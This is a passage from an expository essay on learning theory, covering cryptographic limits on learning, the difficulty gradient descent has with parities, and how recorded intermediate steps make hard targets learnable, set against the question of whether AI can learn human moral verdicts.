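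Learning Rule C takes few examples. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the finite-class formula gives about 1,870 examples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If each wrong key disagrees with the right one on about half of all acts, as one would expect, 135 examples eliminate all the wrong keys with 99% confidence. But trying every key would take about ten trillion years on a machine that tested a billion billion keys per second.

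### Why no fast learner can predict the verdicts

The learner only has to predict verdicts, not find the key, but even that is infeasible. The proof shows that a learner that succeeded could be used as a test for randomness.

Suppose a fast learner predicts rule C's verdicts on new acts with 95% accuracy. A tester receives a sealed box that gives verdicts either by rule C, with a random key, or from a table of coin flips. The tester collects the box's verdicts on some random acts, trains the learner on them, and has it predict the verdict on an act it has not seen. The prediction is right 95% of the time if the box uses rule C, but only half the time if it uses coin flips, because the earlier verdicts then carry no information about the new act. A few dozen new acts are enough to tell which one the box uses. Since the learner is fast, the test is fast too, which contradicts the assumption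 that rule C's program is pseudorandom.

A learner with 51% accuracy would lead to the same contradiction, but the tester would need about 54,000 new acts. So no fast learner can do noticeably better than guessing. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it covers neural networks of any size, any training method, and learners that choose their own examples.

### Simpler rules that are just as hard

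Rule C's program runs through 100 rounds of scrambling. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, found much simpler targets by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages to her and keeps the decryption key secret. Eve, the eavesdropper, can use the program to encrypt as many messages as she likes. Each message paired with its encrypted version is an example of decryption. If Eve could learn to decrypt from these examples, she could read other people's messages to Alice. Yet Alice decrypts easily, so a small circuit for decryption exists.

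In the RSA cryptosystem, Alice multiplies two primes to get N and publishes it with an exponent e. To encrypt a message x, a sender computes the remainder of x^e after division by N. Alice recovers x by doing the same calculation on the encrypted message with her secret exponent d. With N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 2 becomes 8, and 8⁷ leaves the remainder 2. Kearns and Valiant's target function takes the encrypted message y and returns the last bit of x. Earlier work had shown that anyone who can guess this bit noticeably better than chance can recover all of x.

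Kearns and Valiant made the target simpler still by including the remainders of y, y², y⁴ and so on in every example. Decrypting then only requires multiplying the right remainders together, which a shallow circuit can do. In the small case these are 8, 31 and 4, and their product again leaves the remainder 2. Kearns and Valiant concluded that no fast learner can learn all Boolean formulas, all simple finite automata, or all threshold circuits of a certain fixed depth, which they compare to simplified neural networks. This is because a fast learner for any of these classes, even one only slightly better than guessing, could break RSA and factor large numbers of a common type.

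Some other hardness results no longer hold when the learner can use a richer hypothesis class. Kearns and Valiant cite work on rules of the form "all of these features, or all of those". Under a standard assumption, these rules are infeasible to learn if the learner must state its answer in the same form, but easy to learn if it may use a more general kind of formula. Kearns and Valiant's own results hold for any hypothesis that a machine can evaluate quickly, so a bigger network would not help.

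### Small neural networks

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient learner can learn every function that small neural networks compute. The inputs are lists of d numbers from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and the labels are the exact outputs of an unknown network with two hidden layers. The learner succeeds if it outputs any function whose average squared error is small.

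The assumption concerns a problem called learning with rounding. Each example uses a list x of whole numbers and a secret list w, which stays the same across examples. Multiplying the matching entries of x and w, adding the products, and dividing by q leaves a remainder. The learner sees x and only a rounded version of the remainder, which is like knowing which quarter of a clock the hour hand is in. The learner could find w from exact remainders by solving linear equations, but no known fast method can find w from rounded ones, or even tell the examples from random ones.

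The better-known problem of learning with errors replaces the rounding with small random errors. Noisy parity is much the same problem on a clock with two hours. It resembles rule B with some verdicts flipped at random, except that any number of features may matter. If only six mattered, a computer could check all 1.19 billion sets of six.

Each of the main results therefore depends on some unproved assumption:

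| Class of targets | What the learner sees | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small circuits | Verdicts on inputs it chooses | One-way functions exist | Goldreich and colleagues |
| Formulas, simple automata, shallow threshold circuits | Random examples from a specially built distribution | RSA or factoring is hard | Kearns and Valiant |
| Networks with two hidden layers | Exact outputs on Gaussian inputs | Learning with rounding is hard | Chen and colleagues |
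| Networks of some larger fixed depth | Outputs on inputs it chooses | Learning with errors is hard | Chen and colleagues |
| Networks with one hidden layer | Outputs with slight random noise | A continuous version of learning with errors is hard | *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) |

The networks in these proofs have a secret encoded in their weights, and they grow with the number of inputs. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm that can learn networks of any depth in time polynomial in d, provided the units have no constant terms and the number of units and level of error are fixed. Some small networks can therefore be learned quickly, but no fast method can learn all of them.

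### What a good model learns instead

A network trained on pseudorandom data still ends up with some model of them. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proved what the best feasible model must look like. His measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(D‖μ) = the average of log₂(D(x)/μ(x)) over strings x drawn from D.

This is how many extra bits per string one needs to encode data from D using the model μ instead of the true probabilities. Language models are trained to make it small.

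Let D be the distribution of the n-bit strings that a cryptographic pseudorandom generator produces from random seeds, and let U be the uniform distribution, in which every n-bit string has probability 2^(−n). Let μ be any model that a circuit of polynomial size can compute. Suppose also that μ gives every string a probability of at least 2^(−n^k), for some fixed k. The theorem is that if

KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U),

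then KL(U‖μ) is negligible, which means that for every constant c it falls below 1/n^c once n is large enough. So any feasible model that fits the data at least as well as coin flips do is itself almost identical to coin flips.

The proof uses the model to build a test for randomness, f(x) = log₂(2^(−n)/μ(x)). The average of f over U is KL(U‖μ), which is never negative. Its average over D is KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U), which is at most zero by assumption. A small circuit can compute f, so if the two averages differed noticeably, f would quickly distinguish D from U. The averages must therefore be almost equal, which means KL(U‖μ) is at most slightly above zero. Fortnow also shows that μ is statistically close to U even without the minimum probability. He argues that the conditions suit language models, which compute a probability for each next token and never set one to exactly zero.

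Such a model is still far from the true distribution. If every 128-bit seed gives a different 1,000-bit string, only 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings ever occur, and KL(D‖U) is 872 bits. Even someone who knew the generator's program couldn't write a fast model that did noticeably better, because each string comes from a new seed. Rule C, by contrast, has a fast and perfect predictor, the program with the right key, but no fast learner can find it. In a similar example from Fortnow, one key encrypts all the messages, and the data pair each encrypted message with its original.

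These results contradict the literal version of Altman's claim that a network can learn the rules behind any distribution. A network trained on rule C would learn that about half of all acts are "wrong". If it gave every new act a 50% chance of being wrong, its probabilities would be well calibrated, but it could not identify which acts are wrong or explain why. Fortnow emphasizes the advantage of giving probabilities, which let a model cope with a world too complicated to predict exactly.

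Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a learner with limited computing can extract from data from what it must treat as chance. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, they take the one that minimizes

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)),

which is the program's own length in bits plus the number of bits it needs to encode the data X. The length of this best program is the "epiplexity" of the data, and the rest is their time-bounded entropy. For the output of a pseudorandom generator, they prove that the entropy is almost the maximum and that the epiplexity is close to a small constant. Like Fortnow, they find that a feasible learner has essentially nothing to extract.

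A learner can still learn a lot about some processes that it cannot follow exactly. It cannot predict the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, but it can learn how often the various states occur. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and moving shapes emerge. A learner without the computing power to run the rules for long can learn the types of shape and how they behave, and its model may then contain more structure than the rules do. Human conduct seems closer to these processes than to a cipher, since most people can tell that a friend will resent a broken promise without being able to simulate the friend's brain.

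### Conditional results about whole classes

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If P equalled NP, machines could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They could then find rule C's key, because checking a key against the examples is quick. A proof that rule C is unlearnable would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP, which is an open question.

The theorems are also worst-case results, meaning they rule out a learner that succeeds on every function in a class. The class of Boolean formulas contains Kearns and Valiant's decryption rules, but also "wrong if it causes pain and the person did not consent", which is easy to learn. In a keyed family such as rule C, even a typical key makes the rule hard to learn. But someone has built those rules around a random key, so their difficulty does not show that a typical rule found in nature or society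 is hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant also chose the distribution of examples to suit their proof. To apply any of these theorems to human values, one would have to show that the values resemble the hard members of the class.

Computing the right answer can also be hard, which is a different problem from learning a rule. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) finds that most problems posed by the major ethical theories are intractable in the worst case, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He compares these problems to choosing the best salad from 30 ingredients whose tastes interact, which gives over a billion combinations. An ideal utilitarian may well face such a problem when she weighs the consequences of her actions. But people don't solve it when they make moral judgments, so a machine that learns their judgments only has to reproduce what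 their brains compute.

### The assumptions in late 2026

Several hardness assumptions were refuted or challenged in 2026, in some cases because of AI. The most surprising result concerned two problems that machines could already solve in polynomial time. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Many researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For 3SUM with a million numbers, the smaller exponent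 would save about 1% of the steps if constant factors were ignored, but the paper describes those factors as enormous.

This result does not affect one-way functions, learning with errors or noisy parity, because cryptography needs problems that have no polynomial-time solution. *Breaking Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Nogler, Sheffield and Xi, 2026) reports a 2025 result by Alman, Huang and Yeo that if one-way functions do not exist, then k-SUM, the version of 3SUM with k numbers, is easier on average than researchers had assumed. The reverse does not follow, so a faster algorithm for 3SUM is not evidence against one-way functions.

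Learning with errors faced a more direct challenge in August 2026, when *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed a fast quantum algorithm that, through known connections, would also have solved some versions of learning with errors. Within two weeks, *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) proved that the algorithm cannot work. Simon posted a revised version on October 8, but the refutation still stood, according to PostQuantum's *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). The assumption that learning with errors is hard is therefore about as secure as it was before August.

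In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to effectively halve the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK uses lattices, the same kind of mathematics that underlies learning with errors. But according to PostQuantum, the attack exploits a symmetry of the particular number system HAWK relies on, and the attack paper identifies other systems without this weakness. Plain learning with errors does not use HAWK's number system. The same model also improved an attack on a version of AES, a standard cipher that could serve as rule C's program. That version has seven rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher has ten and remains secure.

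Kearns and Valiant's result assumes that large numbers cannot be factored in polynomial time. PostQuantum's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers rose from 829 bits, set in 2020, to 896 bits in September 2026 with the help of AI agents. This makes keys of that size unsafe, but it does not show that factoring takes only polynomial time, so the assumption stands for longer keys. A large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time using Peter Shor's algorithm from the 1990s, so Kearns and Valiant's result would no longer limit a learner that had one.

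None of these events solved noisy parity either. The closest may be an attack on Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* describes the attack as important. It is a distinguisher, so it detects the special structure of the scheme's codes, whereas noisy parity corresponds to decoding random codes without that structure. After such a year, it is reasonable to be less confident in any single assumption. The safest is that one-way functions exist, because only one of many candidates has to survive.

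### What a value in this class would be like

Suppose a woman's values worked like rule C. A friend who had heard thousands of her verdicts could not predict her verdict on a new case better than chance. Knowing that an act caused pain would not change the odds that she condemned it, and a trivial change to the act would reverse her verdict half the time. Yet she would judge quickly and always give the same verdict on the same case. Real moral judgments are not like this, because even crude considerations such as pain and consent predict them much better than chance.

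Some part of a person's values could still be this hard to learn. If simple considerations decided 90% of her verdicts and a keyed rule decided the rest, a fast learner could predict the 90% and would have to guess the others, getting about half of them right, for 95% accuracy overall. The verdicts it had to guess would look inconsistent. One could check by asking her about the same cases some months later, without reminding her of her answers. If her verdicts changed at random, there was no rule to learn. If she repeated them, the learner has missed something, although the reason may be a feature it could not see or too few examples, rather than a hard-to-learn rule.

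People sometimes use pseudorandom functions to decide what to do. Bogdanov and Rosen describe how Alice can attach a tag to each message, computed from the message and a key she shares with Bob, so that he can reject forgeries. A bank clerk may rely on such a tag when deciding whether to make a payment, and no feasible learner could predict the valid tags from past orders. But the hard part is learning a fact, whether the customer sent the order. The value involved, that a bank should not pay out on forged orders, is easy to learn, and an AI system with the key could check the tag itself.

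## What gradient descent can and cannot learn

No fast algorithm can learn rule C, but one can find rule B's six features as long as all the verdicts are correct. Whether gradient descent can also find them matters in practice, because developers use it to train nearly all neural networks. They mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

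Altman's claim has surprisingly strong support. Abbe and Sandon proved in *On the universality of deep learning* that SGD can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn. Suppose an algorithm learns a family of targets with a certain accuracy, and its running time and number of examples grow at most polynomially with n, the number of input features. Then some network of polynomial size reaches almost the same accuracy after polynomially many steps of SGD, even if the gradients contain small errors. A fast program can construct this network without any data or knowledge of which target in the family is the true one. For any fixed limit on time and examples, such as n³, one starting network works for every family that some algorithm can learn within that limit.

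### How a network can run another algorithm

In the proof, SGD carries out the other algorithm. A learning algorithm that takes examples one at a time reads each example and its own memory, then changes part of that memory. If the algorithm is efficient, a circuit of modest size can compute these changes. One part of Abbe and Sandon's network implements this circuit. Another part serves as the memory, where the values of certain weights represent the stored bits. A step of SGD changes each weight according to how much it affects the error on the current example. Abbe and Sandon wired the network so that each step changes the memory weights as the circuit requires and leaves the circuit intact. After the last example, the circuit uses the memory to predict the verdict on a new act.

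A network needs enough memory to learn parities. Abbe and Sandon cite a result by Ran Raz that networks with far fewer than n² connections cannot learn parities in polynomial time when a parity may depend on any number of the n features, although such networks can represent them. A purpose-built network with about n² connections can learn them.

In this construction, gradient descent does little more than write to memory. The ability to learn comes from the algorithm the designers put in the starting weights. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which contain no such algorithm. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to train a network their way. They conclude only that anyone who wants to prove that deep learning has limits must make a further assumption, for instance about the starting weights.

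### Batch size and precision

The construction also depends on SGD responding to individual examples. In practice, developers average the gradient over a batch of b examples, and computers round the result. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how batch size and rounding affect what SGD can learn. In its analysis, each entry of the gradient is clipped to between −1 and 1, then rounded to a multiple of ρ. If bρ is less than 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can still imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If bρ² exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the size of the training run, no network trained by SGD can do more than a weaker kind of learner that sees only averages over the whole population.

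With fine precision, a batch average can reveal a single example. In a batch of b examples, the share that has some property is always a multiple of 1/b, so if the error is less than 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact count. Training can then count how many examples begin with a certain string of bits, lengthen the string until only one example matches, and read off the rest of that example bit by bit. This fails with coarse precision because the average over a random batch differs from the population average by about 1/√b, and a larger rounding error hides whatever was particular to the batch.

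For ρ = 0.001, SGD keeps its full power with batches of up to 124 examples. It loses that power with batches larger than about a million times a logarithmic factor, and the theorems don't cover the sizes in between. Abbe and colleagues note that developers often train deep networks with only a few bits of precision. *Polynomial-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2023) showed that SGD also loses its universality when there is enough random noise in the starting weights and the gradients.

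### Learning from averages

In the 1990s, Michael Kearns introduced the weaker kind of learner, which learns through statistical queries. In each query it chooses a function Φ of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of Φ over the population, accurate to within τ. For example, it could ask what share of all acts both break a promise and count as wrong, but it could not look at any particular act. The gradient for a weight is also an average over examples, in this case of how much a small change in the weight would alter the error on each one.

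Rule A is easy to learn this way because each relevant feature always pushes the verdict in the same direction. A learner can therefore check one feature at a time, comparing how often acts are wrong with and without it.

For rule B, it helps to write −1 for a feature that is present and +1 for one that is absent, and likewise −1 for "wrong" and +1 for "acceptable". If the six relevant features come first, the verdict is simply their product,

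y = z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆.

Suppose that the features occur independently, each in half of all acts, and that a learner has guessed five of the six features correctly and one incorrectly. Its guess agrees with the true verdict exactly when the feature it missed and the feature it wrongly included are both present or both absent. That happens in half of all acts, so the guess does no better than a coin flip, and neither does a guess with all six features wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result that the correlation between two parities is 1 if they use the same features and 0 otherwise. A learner therefore cannot tell from its accuracy that it is close.

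Asking cleverer questions than "is it this set?" doesn't help much. For any Φ, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² possible sets can change the average by more than τ, and for the rest the learner may receive the same answer as it would if the verdicts were coin flips. With τ = 0.1, a query eliminates at most 100 of the 1.19 billion sets, so the learner may need about 12 million queries. With τ = 0.001, it may need only about 1,200, but estimating each average that precisely takes around a million examples.

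Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, turned this idea into a general measure called cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from a family. For rule B's family it is one in 1.19 billion, because two targets correlate only when their sets are identical. They proved that if cross-predictability shrinks faster than any polynomial as n grows, gradient descent with a little noise fails to learn the family on networks of polynomial size. The cross-predictability of parities shrinks this fast when the number of relevant features grows with n.

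### What rule B would cost

With a fixed number of relevant features, a faint signal remains. Barak and colleagues calculated it for a single unit that adds up all n features and switches on when the total is positive. If k features are relevant, the gradient for a relevant feature's weight equals the correlation between the unit's state and the product of the other k − 1 relevant features. For an irrelevant feature, the gradient equals the unit's correlation with the product of that feature and all k relevant ones, and this correlation is smaller. The gap between the two gradients is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2). For rule B, with n = 100 and k = 6, that is about one part in 100,000. The random error in an average over N examples is about 1/√N, so detecting the gap takes roughly n^(k−1) examples, which is 10 billion for rule B.

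In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture that ordinary networks in general, meaning fully connected ones that start from random weights, also need about n^(k−1) steps if SGD uses a new example at each step. If SGD can reuse examples, they conjecture that n^(k/2) examples are enough, which is a million for rule B.

The examples determine the answer far sooner, and when all the labels are correct, linear algebra finds it quickly. Let s₁ to s₁₀₀ be unknown numbers, 1 for relevant features and 0 for the rest. If an act has features 3, 17 and 40 and people judge it wrong, then s₃ + s₁₇ + s₄₀ must be odd. Every judged act gives such an equation, and a computer can solve the equations in about a million steps by eliminating one unknown after another. Abbe and Sandon put the number of examples needed for n features at n plus a small logarithmic term.

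| Way of learning rule B | Judged acts | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Check every set of six features | 510 are enough | 1.19 billion sets to check |
| Linear algebra | A little over 100 | No mistaken verdicts |
| SGD, each act used once | About 10 billion | Conjecture |
| SGD, acts used repeatedly | About 1 million | Conjecture |

Real verdicts contain mistakes, and even a small share of wrong labels ruins the elimination, because each step combines equations and spreads the errors. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe every algorithm needs a running time that grows like n to some multiple of k once the labels are noisy. With noisy labels, then, gradient descent comes fairly close to the best that anyone expects to be possible on parities with few relevant features. A small network on modern hardware could run 10 billion steps, but collecting 10 billion separately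 judged acts would be impractical, and with ten relevant features instead of six the estimate rises to 10¹⁸.

### Experiments on parities and waves

Networks do learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on problems with 10, 20 or 30 features, of which two, three or four mattered. They used batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, several loss functions and several ways of choosing the starting weights. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. The hardest of these problems has 27,405 possible sets of relevant features, and rule B has about 43,000 times as many. As the number of features grew further, training time began to rise faster than the pattern on small problems had suggested.

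In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped to 100%. When Barak and colleagues examined the weights, they found that those for the relevant features had been growing all along, long before accuracy rose. So a flat learning curve doesn't prove that a network is learning nothing. They also saw no early successes in a million trials, which suggests that SGD wasn't trying sets at random, since a random search would sometimes find the right one early.

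A neural network can fail to learn a rule that depends on many features, as Abbe and Sandon showed in a 2018 experiment. They divided an image into 169 squares, coloured each one black with probability 1/2, and labelled the image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They then trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 such images. After at most 80 passes through the data, the network classified the training images correctly but did no better than guessing on 1,000 new ones. They could have used linear algebra to find the rule from fewer than 200 of the training images.

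Parities have abrupt yes-or-no outputs, but smooth targets can also be hard to learn. In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues studied a target that adds up an unknown subset of n numbers and applies a wave function to the total, so the output rises and falls repeatedly between −1 and 1 as the total grows. A network with one small hidden layer can compute this exactly. They proved that the number of statistical queries needed to learn such targets grows exponentially with n when the answers to the queries have moderate error, whatever network the learner trains. Unlike the proof by Chen and colleagues, this one needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only learners that rely on averages.

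Song and colleagues also tested this by training networks on 50,000 examples with 50, 100 or 200 inputs. They tried one, two and four hidden layers, each with four to eight times as many units as inputs, along with three learning rates and three batch sizes, and kept the best result. Performance depended on s√n, where s is the steepness of the wave and n is the number of inputs. Once s√n reached about 5 (s = 0.5 for 100 inputs), even the best network could hardly beat a constant guess. At that point the total typically varies by about one wavelength, so a learner that has identified only part of the subset can't tell whether the wave is up or down.

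### Recent theory

In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) asked whether a transformer can represent the parity of a whole sequence of bits. They measured how many single-bit changes would alter the output, averaged over all inputs of length n. For parity this average is n, because every change alters the output. They proved that for a transformer with one layer it is at most about √n times a logarithmic factor, so one layer is not enough. Earlier work had shown that two layers are enough, though with some impractical design choices, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a more realistic construction with four. Language models have many more layers, so their difficulty with parities must lie mainly in finding the right weights.

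Parities can be hard to learn even when there are no poor local minima, points where training can get stuck although a better solution exists elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) shows this for tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine their inputs step by step up a tree. These models can represent parities, but gradient descent cannot learn all of those parities in polynomial time. Yet for any target that the model can represent, all local minima have equally low loss, provided that the weights are the smallest ones that produce their output.

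Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points may cause the trouble instead. A saddle point is a level spot on the error surface from which some direction still leads down. For the parity of n inputs, they found a half-learned state from which moving a distance r lowers the error by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 64 inputs and r = 0.1, that limit is 10⁻³³ times the constant. They have not proved that training passes through such points, but such flatness would explain the long plateaus in Barak and colleagues' experiments.

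A larger network can learn from less data. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) uses an idealized model of training to compare the width needed to represent a parity with the width needed to discover it. About k hidden units can represent a parity of k known features, however many other features there are. Discovering the features requires the network's effective width multiplied by the number of examples to reach about n^(k−1), ignoring constants and logarithms. For rule B, 10,000 units and a million examples would be enough. Effective width counts only units that compute substantially different functions, so near-duplicates add nothing. This may be why Barak and colleagues found that, beyond a certain size, wider networks learned parities no faster.

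### Targets whose parts give a signal

Rule B is hard because no part of it helps until the learner has nearly all of it. The conjecture by Abbe and colleagues makes this precise and also identifies targets that are easy. They compare two targets that depend on four features each:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

A learner with unlimited computing power needs about as many examples for the first target as for the second, but SGD learns the first far more easily. The first target is a "staircase". The feature z₁ correlates with it directly, so the network soon learns z₁. The product z₁z₂ then has only one unlearned feature and begins to give a signal of its own, and the network can learn the remaining features one at a time in the same way. The second target has no intermediate terms, so SGD must find all four features at once.

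Any function of yes-or-no features can be written as a weighted sum of products like these. Its leap is the largest number of new features that any product introduces when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, apart from rare coincidences in the weights, SGD takes about n^(L−1) steps to learn a target with leap L and few relevant features, or about n steps if L is 1.

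| Target | Leap | Estimated steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ (rule B) | 6 | 10 billion |

By these estimates, which ignore constant and logarithmic factors, adding a single intermediate product to rule B cuts the training needed to learn it by a factor of about a million. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs, with a two-layer network and a modified form of SGD. They also trained a network of 300 hidden units on a target that depended on 14 of 100 features and whose successive products introduced one, four, four and five new features. The error fell in stages, and the largest leap took the longest, as the conjecture predicts. The conjecture doesn't conflict with the universality theorem because it explicitly excludes networks built to imitate other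 algorithms.

### Whether moral verdicts add up or flip

If human verdicts are mostly additive, like rule A, gradient descent should have little trouble with them. A feature that always pushes the same way shifts the average verdict, so if only a few features matter, rule A has leap 1. But people make exceptions, and a consideration sometimes seems to count in the opposite direction from usual. Philosophers dispute how often reasons really reverse, but how hard a reversal is for gradient descent to learn depends on whether the features involved leave any signal of their own.

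Ordinary exceptions do. Take the rule that an act is wrong if it causes pain and the other person did not consent. With p = −1 for pain and c = −1 for consent, the verdict is

y = ½ + ½p − ½c + ½pc.

Pain and consent each appear on their own as well as in their product, so the leap is 1. If half of all people consent, half of the painful acts are wrong and none of the painless ones are, so a learner will learn that pain matters long before it learns how consent does.

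Even a complete reversal can be easy to learn. Enjoying an act of kindness may make it better, while enjoying an act of cruelty makes it worse. Let c = −1 now stand for cruelty and e = −1 for enjoyment, and score acts by 2c − ce, with higher scores for better acts. Enjoyment then raises the score of a kind act from 1 to 3 and lowers the score of a cruel act from −1 to −3. If cruel and kind acts are equally common, enjoyment by itself is uncorrelated with the score. But cruelty is strongly correlated with it, so this target is a short staircase in which the network can learn the effect of cruelty first and then detect the effect of enjoyment.

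When a rule requires many conditions to hold at once, each condition also correlates with the outcome by itself. Suppose an act counts as a certain offence only if six conditions all hold, and each holds independently in half of all cases. Then one act in 64 is an offence. The share is one in 32 among acts that meet any one of the six conditions, and zero among acts that don't meet it. A tally of a thousand acts would probably be enough to pick out all six conditions from a list of a hundred.

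For a rule to be as hard as rule B, several features must matter only in combination, no smaller group of them can carry any information, and the acts must follow a special distribution. Most morally important features, such as breaking a promise or causing an injury, are absent from most of what people do. If each feature were present in only 10% of acts, rule B would become easy, because most acts would have none or one of the six. An act with a given relevant feature would then be wrong about 66% of the time, and an act without it about 34%. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs are more favourable than coin flips.

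Abbe and Sandon make a similar argument about photographs. The objects in a picture correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, and a random network can already detect that to some extent. Stories about human conduct seem similar. A word such as "screamed" makes pain more likely, and pain makes a verdict of "wrong" more likely. This is an argument from analogy, and a direct test would have to measure how well small groups of features predict people's verdicts. If people repeat a verdict consistently but no small group of features helps to predict it, the verdict might contain a large leap.

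Social life contains a few parities. In a feud, the enemy of an enemy counts as a friend, so whether a man ought to help a stranger can depend on whether the chain of relationships between them contains an even or odd number of enmities. If friends and enemies are equally common, no single link in the chain predicts the answer. A learner that saw only the final verdicts, and didn't know which six of a hundred relationships mattered, would face a problem very like rule B. But people work through such a chain one link at a time, and data that recorded these steps would make the rule far easier to learn.

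## How intermediate steps and reasons make hard targets learnable

Rule B becomes easy to learn if the data show how people reached each verdict. Suppose they go through the six relevant features in a fixed order and write down a running verdict after each one. Every act starts as "acceptable". If it has the first relevant feature, the running verdict becomes "wrong". If it also has the second, the running verdict goes back to "acceptable", and so on. The learner sees all 100 features and the six running verdicts, but nobody tells it which features matter.

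Write −1 for "wrong" and for a feature that is present, as before, and call the running verdicts r₁ to r₆. Then

r₁ = z₁, r₂ = r₁z₂, r₃ = r₂z₃, and so on up to y = r₆ = r₅z₆.

Each step combines at most two things. To find the third relevant feature, the learner notes in which acts the running verdict changed between r₂ and r₃, and looks for the feature present in exactly those acts. It checks 100 candidates at each of six steps, or 600 in all, instead of 1.19 billion sets of six features. If the features occur independently, each in half of all acts, 16 acts are enough to eliminate every wrong candidate with 99% confidence, compared with 37 when the learner sees only final verdicts. Gradient descent gains far more, because by the estimates in the previous section it needs about 100 steps to learn a parity of two features and 10 billion to learn a parity of six.

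Even a much shorter record would help, such as one that named only the relevant features an act had ("wrong, because he lied and broke a promise and it hurt her"). Each of the six features would appear in about half of the explanations, so ten explained verdicts would have a 99% chance of including all six.

Recorded steps would make even rule C learnable. Its program turns the secret key into a 256-bit string and keeps the half that the act's first feature selects. If the record included that half, the learner could get both halves from two acts, one with the first feature and one without. Since it also knows the program, it could then compute the verdict on any act. The proof that rule C is unlearnable still holds, because it assumes that the learner sees only verdicts.

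### What the theorems assume about the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that the same approach works for every function a machine can compute quickly. Any fast computation can be written as a circuit of simple gates, each of which depends on only a few earlier results. If the training data include the correct output of every gate, a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can learn the function through SGD from a polynomial number of examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm could learn some of these functions from inputs and final outputs alone.

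During training, the network is given the correct results of earlier steps before it predicts the next one. After training, it uses its own results, so its mistakes could accumulate. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step. Six steps with a 1% error rate each therefore give at most a 6% chance of a wrong final answer. They also trained transformers on parities in which half of the input bits mattered. With 32 bits, a transformer learned the task easily when the data included intermediate parities. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

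The type of network matters surprisingly little. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even predictors that score each possible next token by a simple weighted sum over the preceding text can learn to approximate any efficiently computable function, given the right dataset. Unlike Altman's similar claim, this result requires the dataset to spell out the computation. Malach acknowledges that supplying long sequences of steps is demanding and often impractical, and proposes measuring a target's difficulty by the number of steps it needs. In one experiment, a plain network with 775 million weights learned from worked examples to multiply two four-digit numbers about as well as a transformer with 7 billion.

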